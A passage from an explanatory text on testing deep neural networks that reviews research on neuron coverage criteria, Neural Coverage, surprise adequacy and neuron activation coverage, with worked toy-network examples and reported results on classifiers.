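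Researchers disagree about how coverage relates to quality, even in ordinary software. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats it as largely established that software improves as developers cover more code and fix the bugs they find. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that code coverage may not correlate with the number of defects that tests detect.

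### Raising coverage on purpose

Ma and colleagues had shown that adding adversarial examples to a test set tends to raise its coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether raising coverage produces more failures. They started from two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes an image in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The team added a penalty to both attacks:

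```
penalty = λ · (sum over layers of KL(layer's activations ‖ uniform))
```

KL measures the distance between distributions, as it does in variational autoencoders. Here it is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, and it grows as a few neurons dominate. A larger λ therefore pushes the search towards images that activate more neurons.

The team generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Four of the networks classified digits, two classified CIFAR-10 images, and two classified driving scenes. Each set began as 100 images. The penalty raised neuron coverage only slightly. At a threshold of 0.2, the average increase was 17.2% of the original value, which would turn 20% coverage into about 23%.

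For each set, the team measured how many images fooled the network, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They calculated 64 correlations between each property and neuron coverage, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations of any strength |
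|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive correlations for failures (0.76 and 0.75) came from the same digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A smaller classifier of similar design gave −0.23 and −0.18 at the same thresholds. On one CIFAR-10 network, the correlations at those thresholds were moderately positive for both attacks (0.52 to 0.59). A tester who measured only one network could easily have reached the wrong general conclusion, in either direction.

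The class balance worsened partly because images of some classes activate more neurons, so a search for higher coverage drifts towards those classes.

The experiment has a weakness as a test of whether coverage predicts failures, because the penalty competes with the attack. The attacks fooled the networks on an average of 65% of images with λ at 0, and 35% with λ at 100,000. Any competing goal might have lowered the rate too, even one unrelated to coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, and their results support that warning well, but they don't claim that coverage is useless.

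### Comparing coverage with robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage is related to robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input. They trained 25 networks on digits and CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on each set of adversarial examples, which gave them 100 networks in total. For every network, they calculated eight coverage measures and two robustness measures, including the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can move before any adversarial example appears.

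The team compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

```
τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

A rank correlation of 1 means two measures rank every pair of networks the same way, −1 means they always disagree, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and improving coverage did not improve robustness.

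This is good evidence that high coverage does not indicate a robust network. It is much weaker evidence about test sets, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks, while a tester usually wants to compare different tests of the same network. Coverage also depends on a network's design, as Byun and colleagues pointed out, so design differences unrelated to testing may have affected the result.

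Yan and colleagues tested the usefulness of coverage more directly. Using eight networks and three datasets, they generated inputs with coverage-guided tools and with gradient-based attacks, then retrained the networks on those inputs. Retraining on data with higher coverage did not consistently make the networks more accurate on adversarial examples, and many effective adversarial examples did not raise coverage. The coverage-guided tools also tended to make larger and more visible changes to the images, which the team compares to giving a program inputs it was never meant to accept.

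One of their findings is less damaging to coverage-guided tools. Networks retrained on the tools' inputs became robust to the kind of changes those tools make, such as blurring, but not to PGD, a gradient attack, while those retrained on PGD examples became robust only to PGD. So the tools find failures that gradient attacks miss. That may be due to the blurring and shifting, however, which a tester can do without measuring coverage.

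*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended this work. In the original experiments, a gradient-based method was better than a coverage-driven one at both uncovering failures and making networks more robust. The new experiments confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective.

Some later results are more favourable to coverage. Yan (2020), not the Yan who led the correlation study, considered three kinds of test effectiveness and reached some positive conclusions in a version revised in 2023, including that structural measures, such as neuron coverage, and non-structural ones complement each other. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) examines testing without an oracle, where the team suspected that earlier findings might not apply. Some measures correlated usefully with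 how comprehensive a test set was, but they were not robust enough in a further check that the team calls invariability analysis. A measure that is right on average over many test sets can still mislead a tester who is choosing between two.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues point out that coverage research has rarely considered other faults, such as mistakes in the model's code or badly chosen settings. The early studies therefore cast doubt on whether coverage predicts how many adversarial examples a test set contains, but they leave open whether it predicts failures on unusual, unaltered photographs.

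### A score without thresholds

Yan and colleagues offered a possible explanation for their results. A program that runs a new statement does something new, but a neuron crossing a threshold may not mean that the network has done anything comparable. The joint distribution of many neurons' activations may matter instead.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) turned this idea into a measure called Neural Coverage (NLC) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, starting from eight requirements for a coverage criterion.

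| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Describe each neuron's output as a continuous number | "On" and "off" hide most of what a neuron does |
| Measure correlations between neurons | Neurons in a layer work together |
| Describe how a layer's outputs are distributed | Networks for different tasks can have the same output ranges but different distributions |
| Take account of density | Rare combinations of outputs may be where failures occur |
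| Be able to use the training data | It shows how the network normally behaves |
| Use matrix calculations | Graphics processors do them quickly |
| Update cheaply after each new test | Fuzzers produce tests one after another |
| Have no settings to choose | Results can change with the setting, and testers have little guidance |

Yuan and colleagues found that existing tools spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, and that rewriting the calculations in matrix form made them more than 100 times faster. The team judged NLC to be the only criterion that met all eight requirements, but this result is less impressive because they wrote the requirements and designed NLC themselves.

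NLC starts from variance, which is the average squared distance of a neuron's outputs from their mean. For two neurons, it uses covariance:

```
cov(i, j) = average of (output of i − mean of i) · (output of j − mean of j)
```

Covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix of a layer lists these values for every pair of neurons. NLC adds up their sizes, ignoring minus signs, and divides by the number of entries. It then adds the results for all layers:

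```
NLC = sum over layers of (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j) / m²
```

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. If the toy network's tests are p, q and t, its hidden layer has this covariance matrix.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.127 | −0.080 | −0.047 |
| h2 | −0.080 | 0.142 | −0.062 |
| h3 | −0.047 | −0.062 | 0.109 |

The covariances between different neurons are all negative because each test activates mainly one neuron. The nine sizes add up to 0.756, so the layer's score is 0.756 / 9 = 0.084.

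To see whether NLC measures variety, Yuan and colleagues took 100 test images and made thousands of copies with faint random noise. They expected the ordinary test images to score highest on any good measure. The table shows how much each set increased coverage beyond what the training data had reached, for a ResNet50 that classifies CIFAR-10 images.

| Measure | 10,000 ordinary images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
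|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 0.38% | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Even the smaller set of noisy copies had three times the multisection coverage of the ordinary images. NLC gave the expected order on this network, on the other image classifiers, and on a network that classifies film reviews, where the team shuffled words instead of adding noise. The older measures were mostly highest for the largest set, which suggests that they depend more on the number of tests than on their variety. This matters for the earlier studies too, since a difference in size alone can make two test sets differ in coverage.

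### When more tests lower the score

A tester would expect an extra test to add coverage or leave it unchanged, since it can't undo what the earlier tests exercised. This property, called monotonicity, holds for the older criteria that count neurons or sections, but not for variance. Kim and colleagues give the example of two tests on which a neuron outputs +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lower the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4, or 62.5. Yet the larger test set is at least as good as the smaller one, and might be better if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases.

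The toy network shows how awkward this can be. Suppose a person wants A whenever x1 is larger than x2, so that v and (0.6, 0.9) are failures.

| Tests | Hidden layer's score |
|---|---|
| p, q, t | 0.084 |
| p, q, t, u | 0.060 |
| p, q, t, u, v | 0.046 |
| p, q, t, u, v, (0.6, 0.9) | 0.043 |

Both failing inputs lower the score. The last one does so even though it activates h2 and h3 together for the first time.

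Yuan and colleagues noticed that variance can fall, so they update NLC only when a new input increases it. In the toy network, the hidden layer's score would then stay at 0.084, and finding either failure would not raise it. The rule also makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the neuron's outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the variance reaches 100 and the later +5 and −5 don't change the result. If +5 and −5 come first, they raise the variance to 25 and the other pair then raises it to 62.5, which is 37.5% lower than the result from the first order.

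Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters by shuffling the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. For CIFAR-10, the lowest NLC was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. For ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. Without shuffling, the results never varied.

A drop of 10% wouldn't reverse the large differences that Yuan and colleagues reported between ordinary images and noisy copies. But it means a tester can't interpret a small difference between two test sets, which matters because coverage is probably most often used to compare a test set with a slightly improved version. Fixing the order makes the result repeatable, but the choice of order is still arbitrary.

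Kim and colleagues found no other criterion that falls short in the same way as NLC, but TensorFuzz's distance rule has a similar problem. The number of activations it stores depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a new activation must be at least 0.2 from every stored one to be added, and three tests give a neuron outputs of 0, 0.15 and 0.30. In that order, TensorFuzz stores the first and the last. If the test with 0.15 comes first, TensorFuzz stores only that one, since both others are within 0.2 of it. The number stored never falls as tests are added, though, so the criterion is monotonic.

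Kim and colleagues suggest that a continuous measure based on the volume the activations span could avoid both problems. For one neuron, this could be the distance between the lowest and highest outputs. The tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5, in any order, leaves it at 20. But this simple version doesn't increase when tests fill the gap between the extremes, and calculating volumes for thousands of neurons may take too much computation.

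### What a single number leaves out

NLC should capture correlations between neurons, but adding up the covariances discards most of the information about them. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, all with a variance of 4:

```
chain          pair
4  1  0        4  0  2
1  4  1        0  4  0
0  1  4        2  0  4
```

In the chain, the middle neuron varies with each of its neighbours, but the outer neurons don't vary with each other. In the pair, the outer neurons vary together and the middle one is independent. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC can't distinguish them. Because the matrix is symmetric, the sum includes each covariance between different neurons twice but each variance only once.

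The team instead proposes the determinant, which is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions in which the outputs spread, so the determinant reflects the volume of that spread. The table compares the determinant with two simpler alternatives that the team rejects, and also includes a layer whose neurons have the same variances but no correlations.

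| Layer | Sum used by NLC | Determinant | Sum of variances | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 12 | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Chain | 16 | 56 | 12 | 5.41 |
| Pair | 16 | 48 | 12 | 6 |

The determinant separates the chain from the pair, but so would almost any formula that treats covariances differently. The determinant can also produce ties, since three uncorrelated neurons with variances of 8, 7 and 1 have the same sum (16) and determinant (56) as the chain.

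More importantly, correlation raises NLC's sum from 12 to 16 but lowers the determinant from 64 to 56 or 48. The determinant seems more sensible if the aim is to measure how much of the possible space the tests reach. Two neurons that always rise and fall together reach only a line through that space, however widely each one varies.

A single constant neuron makes the determinant zero, because its variance and covariances are all zero and form a row of zeros in the matrix. Inputs p, q, u and v never activate h2, so their determinant is zero, and it stays zero however many more inputs the tester adds with x1 above x2. A tester could reasonably take this as a warning that h2 is untested. But if a layer contains a ReLU neuron that no realistic input activates, its determinant is zero for every realistic test set and can't be used to rank test sets.

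The determinant is also zero when one neuron's output follows exactly from the others', or when there are too few tests. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs at least 1,001. Removing constant neurons would deal with one of these cases, and adding a small number to every variance would deal with all of them. However, the tester would have to choose that number, and Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion with no settings. For a single neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it still falls from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using the determinant leaves NLC's fundamental problems unsolved and is slower to calculate.

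Combining the layers causes another problem, because a layer with larger outputs has larger variances and can dominate the total. When Kim and colleagues broke NLC down by layer, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset. In the toy network, doubling h3 and halving its weight in score A leaves the class scores unchanged but raises the hidden layer's score on p, q and t from 0.084 to 0.144. The size of NLC therefore depends partly on the scale of the activations, which can change without affecting what the network does.

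Emphasising the last layer may be reasonable, since deeper layers tend to represent more abstract features and testers often choose one of them. But Yuan and colleagues intended to combine information from all the layers. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, as tools for ordinary software do for each file. The drawback is that one test set may do better than another on one layer and worse on a different layer, so the tester can't tell which is better overall.

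### Which test set is better

To compare NLC with other measures, Yuan and colleagues had to decide in advance which test sets were better. They assumed that ordinary images are more varied than noisy copies of 100 images, and that adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary images because they reveal more failures. They also expected ordinary images to score higher than AP, their set of 1,000 images that an attack had altered without changing the network's answer.

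NLC met all these expectations in the experiments on image classifiers. For ResNet50, the ordinary test images raised NLC by 1.0, while PGD examples made from them raised it by 8.6. Adversarial examples also scored highly on boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage, but so did some of the AP sets. Yuan and colleagues concluded that these two measures respond to how unusual an input is to the network rather than whether it causes a failure.

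Kim and colleagues argue that tests that find more failures need not have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug covers far less code than a thorough set of tests that all pass. Similarly, a set of only adversarial examples might find many failures but leave most normal cases untested. If Kim and colleagues are right, NLC's high score for adversarial examples is not evidence for or against it as a coverage measure.

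They also argue that the AP images are useful tests, because an attack pushes them towards the boundary between classes, where later versions of the network may go wrong. To check this, they made 101 DeepCrime mutants of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ordinary test images killed 44 and the AP images killed 46. This contradicts a strict claim that the ordinary images are better, but a difference of two mutants could easily be chance, so the result is more convincing as a tie. Even a tie makes the expected ranking a poor standard for judging coverage measures.

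The argument about variety is harder to settle. Kim and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 test images into 100 groups by their activations, took one image from each group, and made noisy copies of those 100. They then compared histograms of the copies' activations with those of the full test set, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.00008 for these copies, 0.00006 for copies of 100 random images, and 0.0114 for copies of images from a single group. They conclude that noisy copies need not be less varied than the original images.

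That conclusion seems too strong. The team averaged the histograms over each set, so a low divergence means that a set resembles the full test set on average. A random sample of 100 people can have nearly the same average height as a whole city without including anyone especially tall. The experiment does show that the answer depends on the definition of variety, which Yuan and colleagues never formally defined. A check by Kim and colleagues has a similar limitation. They grouped the test images into 40 clusters and found that 40 images, one from each, represented the full set, but this follows directly from using a measure that ignores differences within a cluster.

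Kim and colleagues suggest building a sequence of test sets in which each set contains the previous one, instead of ranking unrelated sets. The larger set can't be worse, so researchers can check how strongly a criterion responds to the additional tests. Researchers would also need to vary what they add, because otherwise a measure that only counted the tests would do well.

The team considers test generation a fairer evaluation and does not object to that part of the NLC study. Yuan and colleagues started a fuzzer from 1,000 test images and guided it with different criteria. Images generated with NLC had the highest rate of errors. The comparison with the other criteria is more reliable than the one with random changes, because the other criteria used the same loop as NLC, while the random version also skipped the check that rejected excessive alterations. NLC may therefore be useful for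 guiding a search even if its value is a poor measure of how complete a test set is.

### Deciding when to stop

Coverage can guide a fuzzer by showing only whether one input is more promising than another, but a tester deciding when to stop needs to know how much is left to test. Kim and colleagues use a standard definition from ordinary software testing, in which a criterion sets requirements that the tests must meet. If the list of requirements is finite, the tester can calculate the share that has been met.

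NLC has no list of items to cover and no maximum. The same 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images raised NLC by 1.03 for ResNet50 and by 403.95 for VGG16, and a tester can't judge from either number whether testing is nearly complete. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to maximise NLC and suggest that when the variance stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

A plateau can also appear much too early. Suppose a neuron has produced outputs of +10 and −10, so its variance is 100, and a new test gives +12. This is higher than any earlier output, but including it would lower the variance to 98.7, so the test leaves the NLC score unchanged. A single new output raises the score only if it exceeds about 12.2 in either direction. The score would stay flat for any number of tests below that level, tried one at a time, even if some produced outputs outside the earlier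 range.

The older criteria have a maximum and don't depend on the order of the tests, but the maximum is rarely a useful point to stop testing. Tests reach maximum neuron coverage too easily when the threshold is low, and they may never reach the maximum for criteria that include impossible combinations.

Developers of ordinary software face a milder version of this problem. They seldom aim for 100% code coverage, because some lines are unreachable or not worth testing, so they set a reasonable target based on experience. Kim and colleagues think testers of neural networks could do something similar by concentrating on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour. Nobody yet knows how much they would miss. A programmer can usually judge whether an untested line matters by reading it, but a tester has very little basis for judging whether an untested range of a neuron's output matters.

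## Measuring how far an input's activations lie from training

Coverage criteria describe a whole test set, so they are little help in comparing individual inputs. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed scoring each input by how much its activations, rather than its pixels, differ from those of the training data. They reason that a network is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They think a good test set should range from familiar inputs to quite surprising ones, but leave out any so surprising that they no longer belong to the task.

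An activation trace is the list of activations that an input produces in a chosen set of neurons. For example, q's trace in the toy network's hidden layer is (0.1, 0, 0.7). To compute the score, the tester runs the training data through the network, stores the traces, and compares each new input's trace with them.

### Distance to the nearest training traces

The distance version of surprise adequacy works only for classifiers:

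```
surprise of x = (distance from x's trace to a's trace)
                / (distance from a's trace to b's trace)
```

Here a is the training input whose trace is closest to x's, among those the network puts in the same class as x. b is the training input whose trace is closest to a's, among those the network puts in any other class. Dividing the distance between the traces of x and a by the distance between the traces of a and b shows whether x is far from a relative to the gap between classes.

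Suppose p, q and t are the toy network's training data.

| Input | Predicted label | Nearest training trace with that label | Distance to it | Its distance to the other class | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | A | p | 0.68 | 1.13 (to t) | 0.60 |
| v | B | t | 0.80 | 1.07 (to q) | 0.75 |

The traces of u and v are almost equal. Their scores differ mainly because the formula compares u with training inputs labelled A and v with training inputs labelled B. If the network had labelled v as A, v's score would have been 0.66. The measure is therefore only partly internal, because a different label can change the score a lot even when the activations hardly change. Kim, Feldt and Yoo use the predicted class on purpose, since an input may be ordinary compared with all the training data but unusual for the class the network gives it.

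### Likelihood and Mahalanobis distance

A steering network has no classes, so it needs a different formula. The likelihood version uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training trace and averages their heights at the new trace:

```
f(x)          = average over training inputs i of K(trace of x − trace of i)
surprise of x = −log f(x)
```

K is the bell curve, and its width is a setting called the bandwidth. The density f(x) is high where training traces are crowded, so the minus sign makes rare traces score higher. For classifiers, the average again includes only training inputs with the same predicted class as x.

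This calculation compares each new trace with every stored one, which was too slow for a network at Hyundai that labels every pixel of a road scene. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, therefore summarised the stored traces by their mean μ and covariance matrix S:

```
surprise of x = √( (trace of x − μ)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (trace of x − μ) )
```

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from the mean of the training activations. For a single neuron, it is the number of standard deviations from that mean. With more neurons, it also accounts for how their activations vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The activation traces (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47,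 because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

The two formulas can give very different results. In the toy network, h1 is 0.8 for p and 0.1 for q, the two training inputs with label A. The table shows the scores for three other values of h1, calculated from h1 alone with a bandwidth of 0.2.

| Value of h1 | Likelihood version | Mahalanobis version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
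| 0.45 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.57 |

The value 0.45 is the most surprising under the likelihood version, because no training value is near it, but the least surprising possible under the Mahalanobis version, because it is exactly the mean. A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single cluster of traces well, but they don't show a gap between two clusters.

A tester can also compare traces by local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat surface it quadruples it. A common estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the input's trace to its k nearest training traces:

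```
dimensionality = −1 / (average over i of log(r_i / r_k))
```

Distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a value of about 3, and distances of 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40 give about 19. A high value means that the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance. Multiplying every distance by ten does not change the result, so an input can be very far from the training data without scoring highly. The measure is therefore more useful alongside a distance score than as a replacement for one.

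### Turning the scores into coverage

To score a whole test set, the tester divides the range of surprise up to some upper limit into equal buckets and counts the buckets that the tests reach:

```
surprise coverage = buckets reached / all buckets
```

With four buckets between 0 and 1, u falls in the third and v, at 0.753, falls just inside the fourth. The inputs (0.8, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.9), which the toy network gets wrong, score 0.13 and 0.35 and fall in the first and second, so the four inputs together reach 100% coverage. Coverage doesn't depend on the order of the tests, and adding a test never lowers it. But each input can reach only one bucket, so covering all 1,000 buckets that Kim, Feldt and Yoo used takes at least 1,000 tests.

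The tester also has to choose the upper limit, since an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A photograph of a traffic sign would be surprising to a network that classifies animals, but it would be a poor test. The choice of limit has a large effect on coverage. In 2018, the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images had a likelihood-based coverage of 46.2%. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) reported 34.3% with different limits, a different layer and a slightly different network, and neither figure measures how complete the tests are.

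In both papers, adding batches of adversarial examples to the test sets generally raised surprise coverage along with DeepGauge's measures, while neuron coverage hardly changed. The team took this as evidence that surprise coverage measures variety. But the larger test sets alone could explain the rise, as in DeepGauge's own experiments.

### Surprise as a sign of adversarial examples

The original experiments covered a digit classifier, a CIFAR-10 classifier and two driving networks. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo sorted the ordinary test images by how surprising they were, the classifiers were less accurate on the more surprising ones. The 2023 article found the same pattern on more datasets, including ImageNet.

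They then tried to separate ordinary images from adversarial examples made by five kinds of attack, using only the surprise score. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary image, so 50% is no better than guessing. When they used the distance version of the score and all the neurons, the AUC was 97% to 99% for digits, depending on the attack, and 72% to 93% for CIFAR-10.

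The team calculated the likelihood version one layer at a time because calculating it for all the neurons was not feasible, and the results depended heavily on the layer. For CIFAR-10, one layer separated one attack almost perfectly (99.8%) but was the worst layer for two others (51.9% and 56.2%), so a tester who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which layer to use. In the 2023 experiments, the last hidden layer was best in only 17 of 57 cases, although researchers often assume it is the best choice.

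In the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, the AUC for the Carlini–Wagner attack was only 38%, meaning that images altered to fool the network tended to score as closer to the training data than ordinary images did. The result also depends heavily on how many neurons are kept. Testers usually drop neurons that barely vary, because the likelihood calculation can fail on them. In the 2023 article, keeping 120 of the layer's 128 neurons gave an AUC of 34% for this attack, while keeping 111 gave 64%.

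Kim, Feldt and Yoo also tested whether surprise can guide retraining. They retrained networks on 100 altered images drawn from the least surprising quarter of the range, the lower half, the lower three-quarters, or all of it. The full range did best in 13 of 23 comparisons, more than expected by chance. The headline improvement of up to 77.5% is relative. It comes from a digit classifier whose accuracy on one set of adversarial examples was 15.6% after retraining on the narrowest range and 27.7% after retraining on the widest. Most of this gain disappeared when the team repeated the comparison for the 2023 article, where the figures were 24.6% and 28.9%.

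### Replication and cost

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella repeated part of the work on handwritten digits in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021). They trained 100 copies of one network, differing only in the random parts of training, and measured how well surprise separated ordinary digits from adversarial ones and from realistically corrupted ones, such as digits with changed contrast.

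| Version | Adversarial digits, mean AUC | Corrupted digits, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 97% | 84% |
| Likelihood | 92% | 78% |

The replication supports the original claim, though surprise was clearly worse at recognising realistic corruption than deliberate attacks. For adversarial digits, the likelihood version's AUC ranged from 88% to 96% across the 100 copies of the network, a variation that testing a single network would not have revealed. The distance version varied less. Weiss and colleagues advise calculating the likelihood version on several independently trained networks, which adds computation to a method that already requires a lot.

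Weiss and colleagues cut the distance version's time for 10,000 digits from 132 seconds to 4 on a desktop computer by processing many inputs at once, without changing the results. They also tried to save time by comparing each input with only a sample of the training data. With a random third of the data, the distance version's AUC for adversarial digits fell by less than 1%. Two more elaborate sampling methods, one that avoided outliers and one that avoided near-duplicates, did no better.

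The 2023 article gives times in seconds for larger datasets, using all the training data. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Likelihood | Distance | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 325 | 1,805 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 432 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 16,276 | not reported | 15,304 |

The Mahalanobis version is much faster except on very large datasets. For ImageNet, running the training images through the network took about 70% of the time. Every version requires this step, so the simpler formula saved little time.

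Using a tenth of the training data usually ranked the inputs by surprise in nearly the same order as using all of it. But for the Mahalanobis version on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation with the full calculation was only 0.64. This is probably because a tenth of the data leaves about 50 images for each of the 100 classes, while the layer has 64 neurons. A covariance matrix for 64 neurons has no inverse with fewer than 65 traces.

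The team recommends the Mahalanobis version as the default because it takes little compute and mostly agrees with the others. On CIFAR-10, however, the rank correlation with the distance version was 0.23 for the Mahalanobis version and 0.10 for the likelihood version. A tester who switches to the Mahalanobis version may get a quite different list of surprising inputs.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) describes an implementation that returns a surprise of 0 in the rare cases when density estimation fails. A tester could mistake this 0 for a sign that the input is similar to the training data.

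All three versions need the training data, which a company that buys a network may not have. In *DANDI*, Kim and Yoo replace this data with images from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They report that scores based on these images rank inputs as effectively as those based on the training data when testing DeepCrime mutants.

### How well training covers each neuron's state

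Surprise adequacy compares whole traces, while *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) treats each neuron separately. It measures how often the training data put each neuron in the state that a new input produces, whereas coverage usually measures how many neurons the tests activate.

A neuron's state combines its output z with its influence on the network's confidence:

```
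state = sigmoid(α · z · g)
```

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets its steepness. The influence g is the gradient that measures how fast the class probabilities move away from being equal as z rises. A neuron's state is therefore near 0.5 if its output is close to zero, if it barely affects the result, or if the network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities.

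For u, the toy network gives A a probability of 0.505, so g for h1 is 0.005 and z · g is 0.0006. For v, z · g is −0.0004. The two inputs get nearly the same state because the formula uses probabilities, which hardly change between u and v. The distance version of surprise, by contrast, gave them clearly different scores. But the formula still depends on the network's output as well as its activations.

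The tester builds a histogram of each neuron's states over some of the training data and calculates

```
coverage of a state = min(density of that state, r) / r
score of an input   = average coverage over all the neurons in a layer
```

The setting r is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. With r at 1, three neurons in states with densities of 2, 0.5 and 0 have coverages of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the input scores their average, 0.5. The tester adds the scores from several layers and treats an input with a low total as out-of-distribution.

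Liu and colleagues compared neuron activation coverage with 21 other detectors. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet received ordinary test images and images from unrelated collections, such as textures, and each detector had to tell them apart. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ordinary images, neuron activation coverage wrongly accepted 18% of the unrelated images for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. The next-best detectors accepted 24% and 51%. These were the best average results at the time, but a detector that accepts 40% of unrelated images is a weak safeguard.

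Some individual results are also weaker than the averages suggest. When the unrelated images were photographs of places, the CIFAR-100 detector's AUC was 73%, lower than that of nine of the twelve rivals in the main comparison. For ImageNet, the detector's lead comes from averaging results over two networks. On ResNet50 alone, its average AUC was 95.3%, below the 95.7% of a rival called ASH, but ASH performed close to chance on the other network.

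The choice of layers also affects this method. Using only the last of four blocks of layers gave an AUC of 58% for CIFAR-100, and adding the block before it raised this to 85%. In one ImageNet experiment, the detector accepted 36% of unrelated images when it used the neurons' raw outputs, and 17% when it multiplied them by each neuron's influence on the network's output. Much of the method's advantage over a purely internal measure therefore seems to come from including this influence.

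Liu and colleagues also used the measure to choose between versions of a network saved during training, preferring those whose training data covered a wider range of neuron states. On four datasets with unfamiliar kinds of images, the chosen versions were on average 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than those chosen by validation accuracy. The gain is small but more encouraging than the weak link Dong and colleagues found between coverage and robustness.

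### From surprising to wrong

A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. In their replication, Weiss and colleagues counted a corrupted digit as a successful detection if it was more surprising than an ordinary one, whether or not the network misclassified it. A high AUC in such an experiment shows that surprise can separate corrupted images from ordinary ones, but not how many of the surprising images cause failures.

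In the toy network, high surprise and misclassification don't always coincide. If A is the right label whenever x1 is larger than x2, the network classifies u correctly, although its surprise is 0.60, but misclassifies (0.8, 0.9), whose surprise is only 0.13. The trace of (0.8, 0.9) is (0, 0.1, 0.7), which is very close to q's because h3 dominates both, but only q belongs in class A.

In real networks, an input can be surprising because of a feature that may not matter to the task, and an unsurprising input can still fool the network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that some road images DeepXplore generated for a driving network were highly surprising although they looked barely distorted. The images had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data but need not affect where the road goes. The Carlini–Wagner digits fooled the network classifying them, yet were less surprising than ordinary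 digits when measured in its last hidden layer.

*Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations* (Marhaba, 2022) used a variant of the likelihood version of the score to filter inputs to networks that classify pictures of clothing. The filter rejected any input whose trace was too unlikely for its predicted class. On adversarial, shifted and rotated images, it removed up to 70% to 90% of the misclassifications, often without rejecting many correctly classified images. It could not catch the minority of altered images that stayed within the range of the training data. The results also varied by class, so an overall figure could hide a class that the filter protects poorly.

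The share of surprising inputs that a network misclassifies also depends on its overall error rate. The digit classifier in the 2018 experiments was 99.31% accurate, so it made 69 errors on 10,000 test images. If a tester examines the 500 most surprising images, the network will have classified at least 431 of them (86%) correctly, even if they include every error. The CIFAR-10 classifier made about 1,770 errors, so all 500 of its most surprising images could be errors. Surprise can still help a tester decide which images to examine first, but a high score doesn't establish that the network misclassified a particular image.

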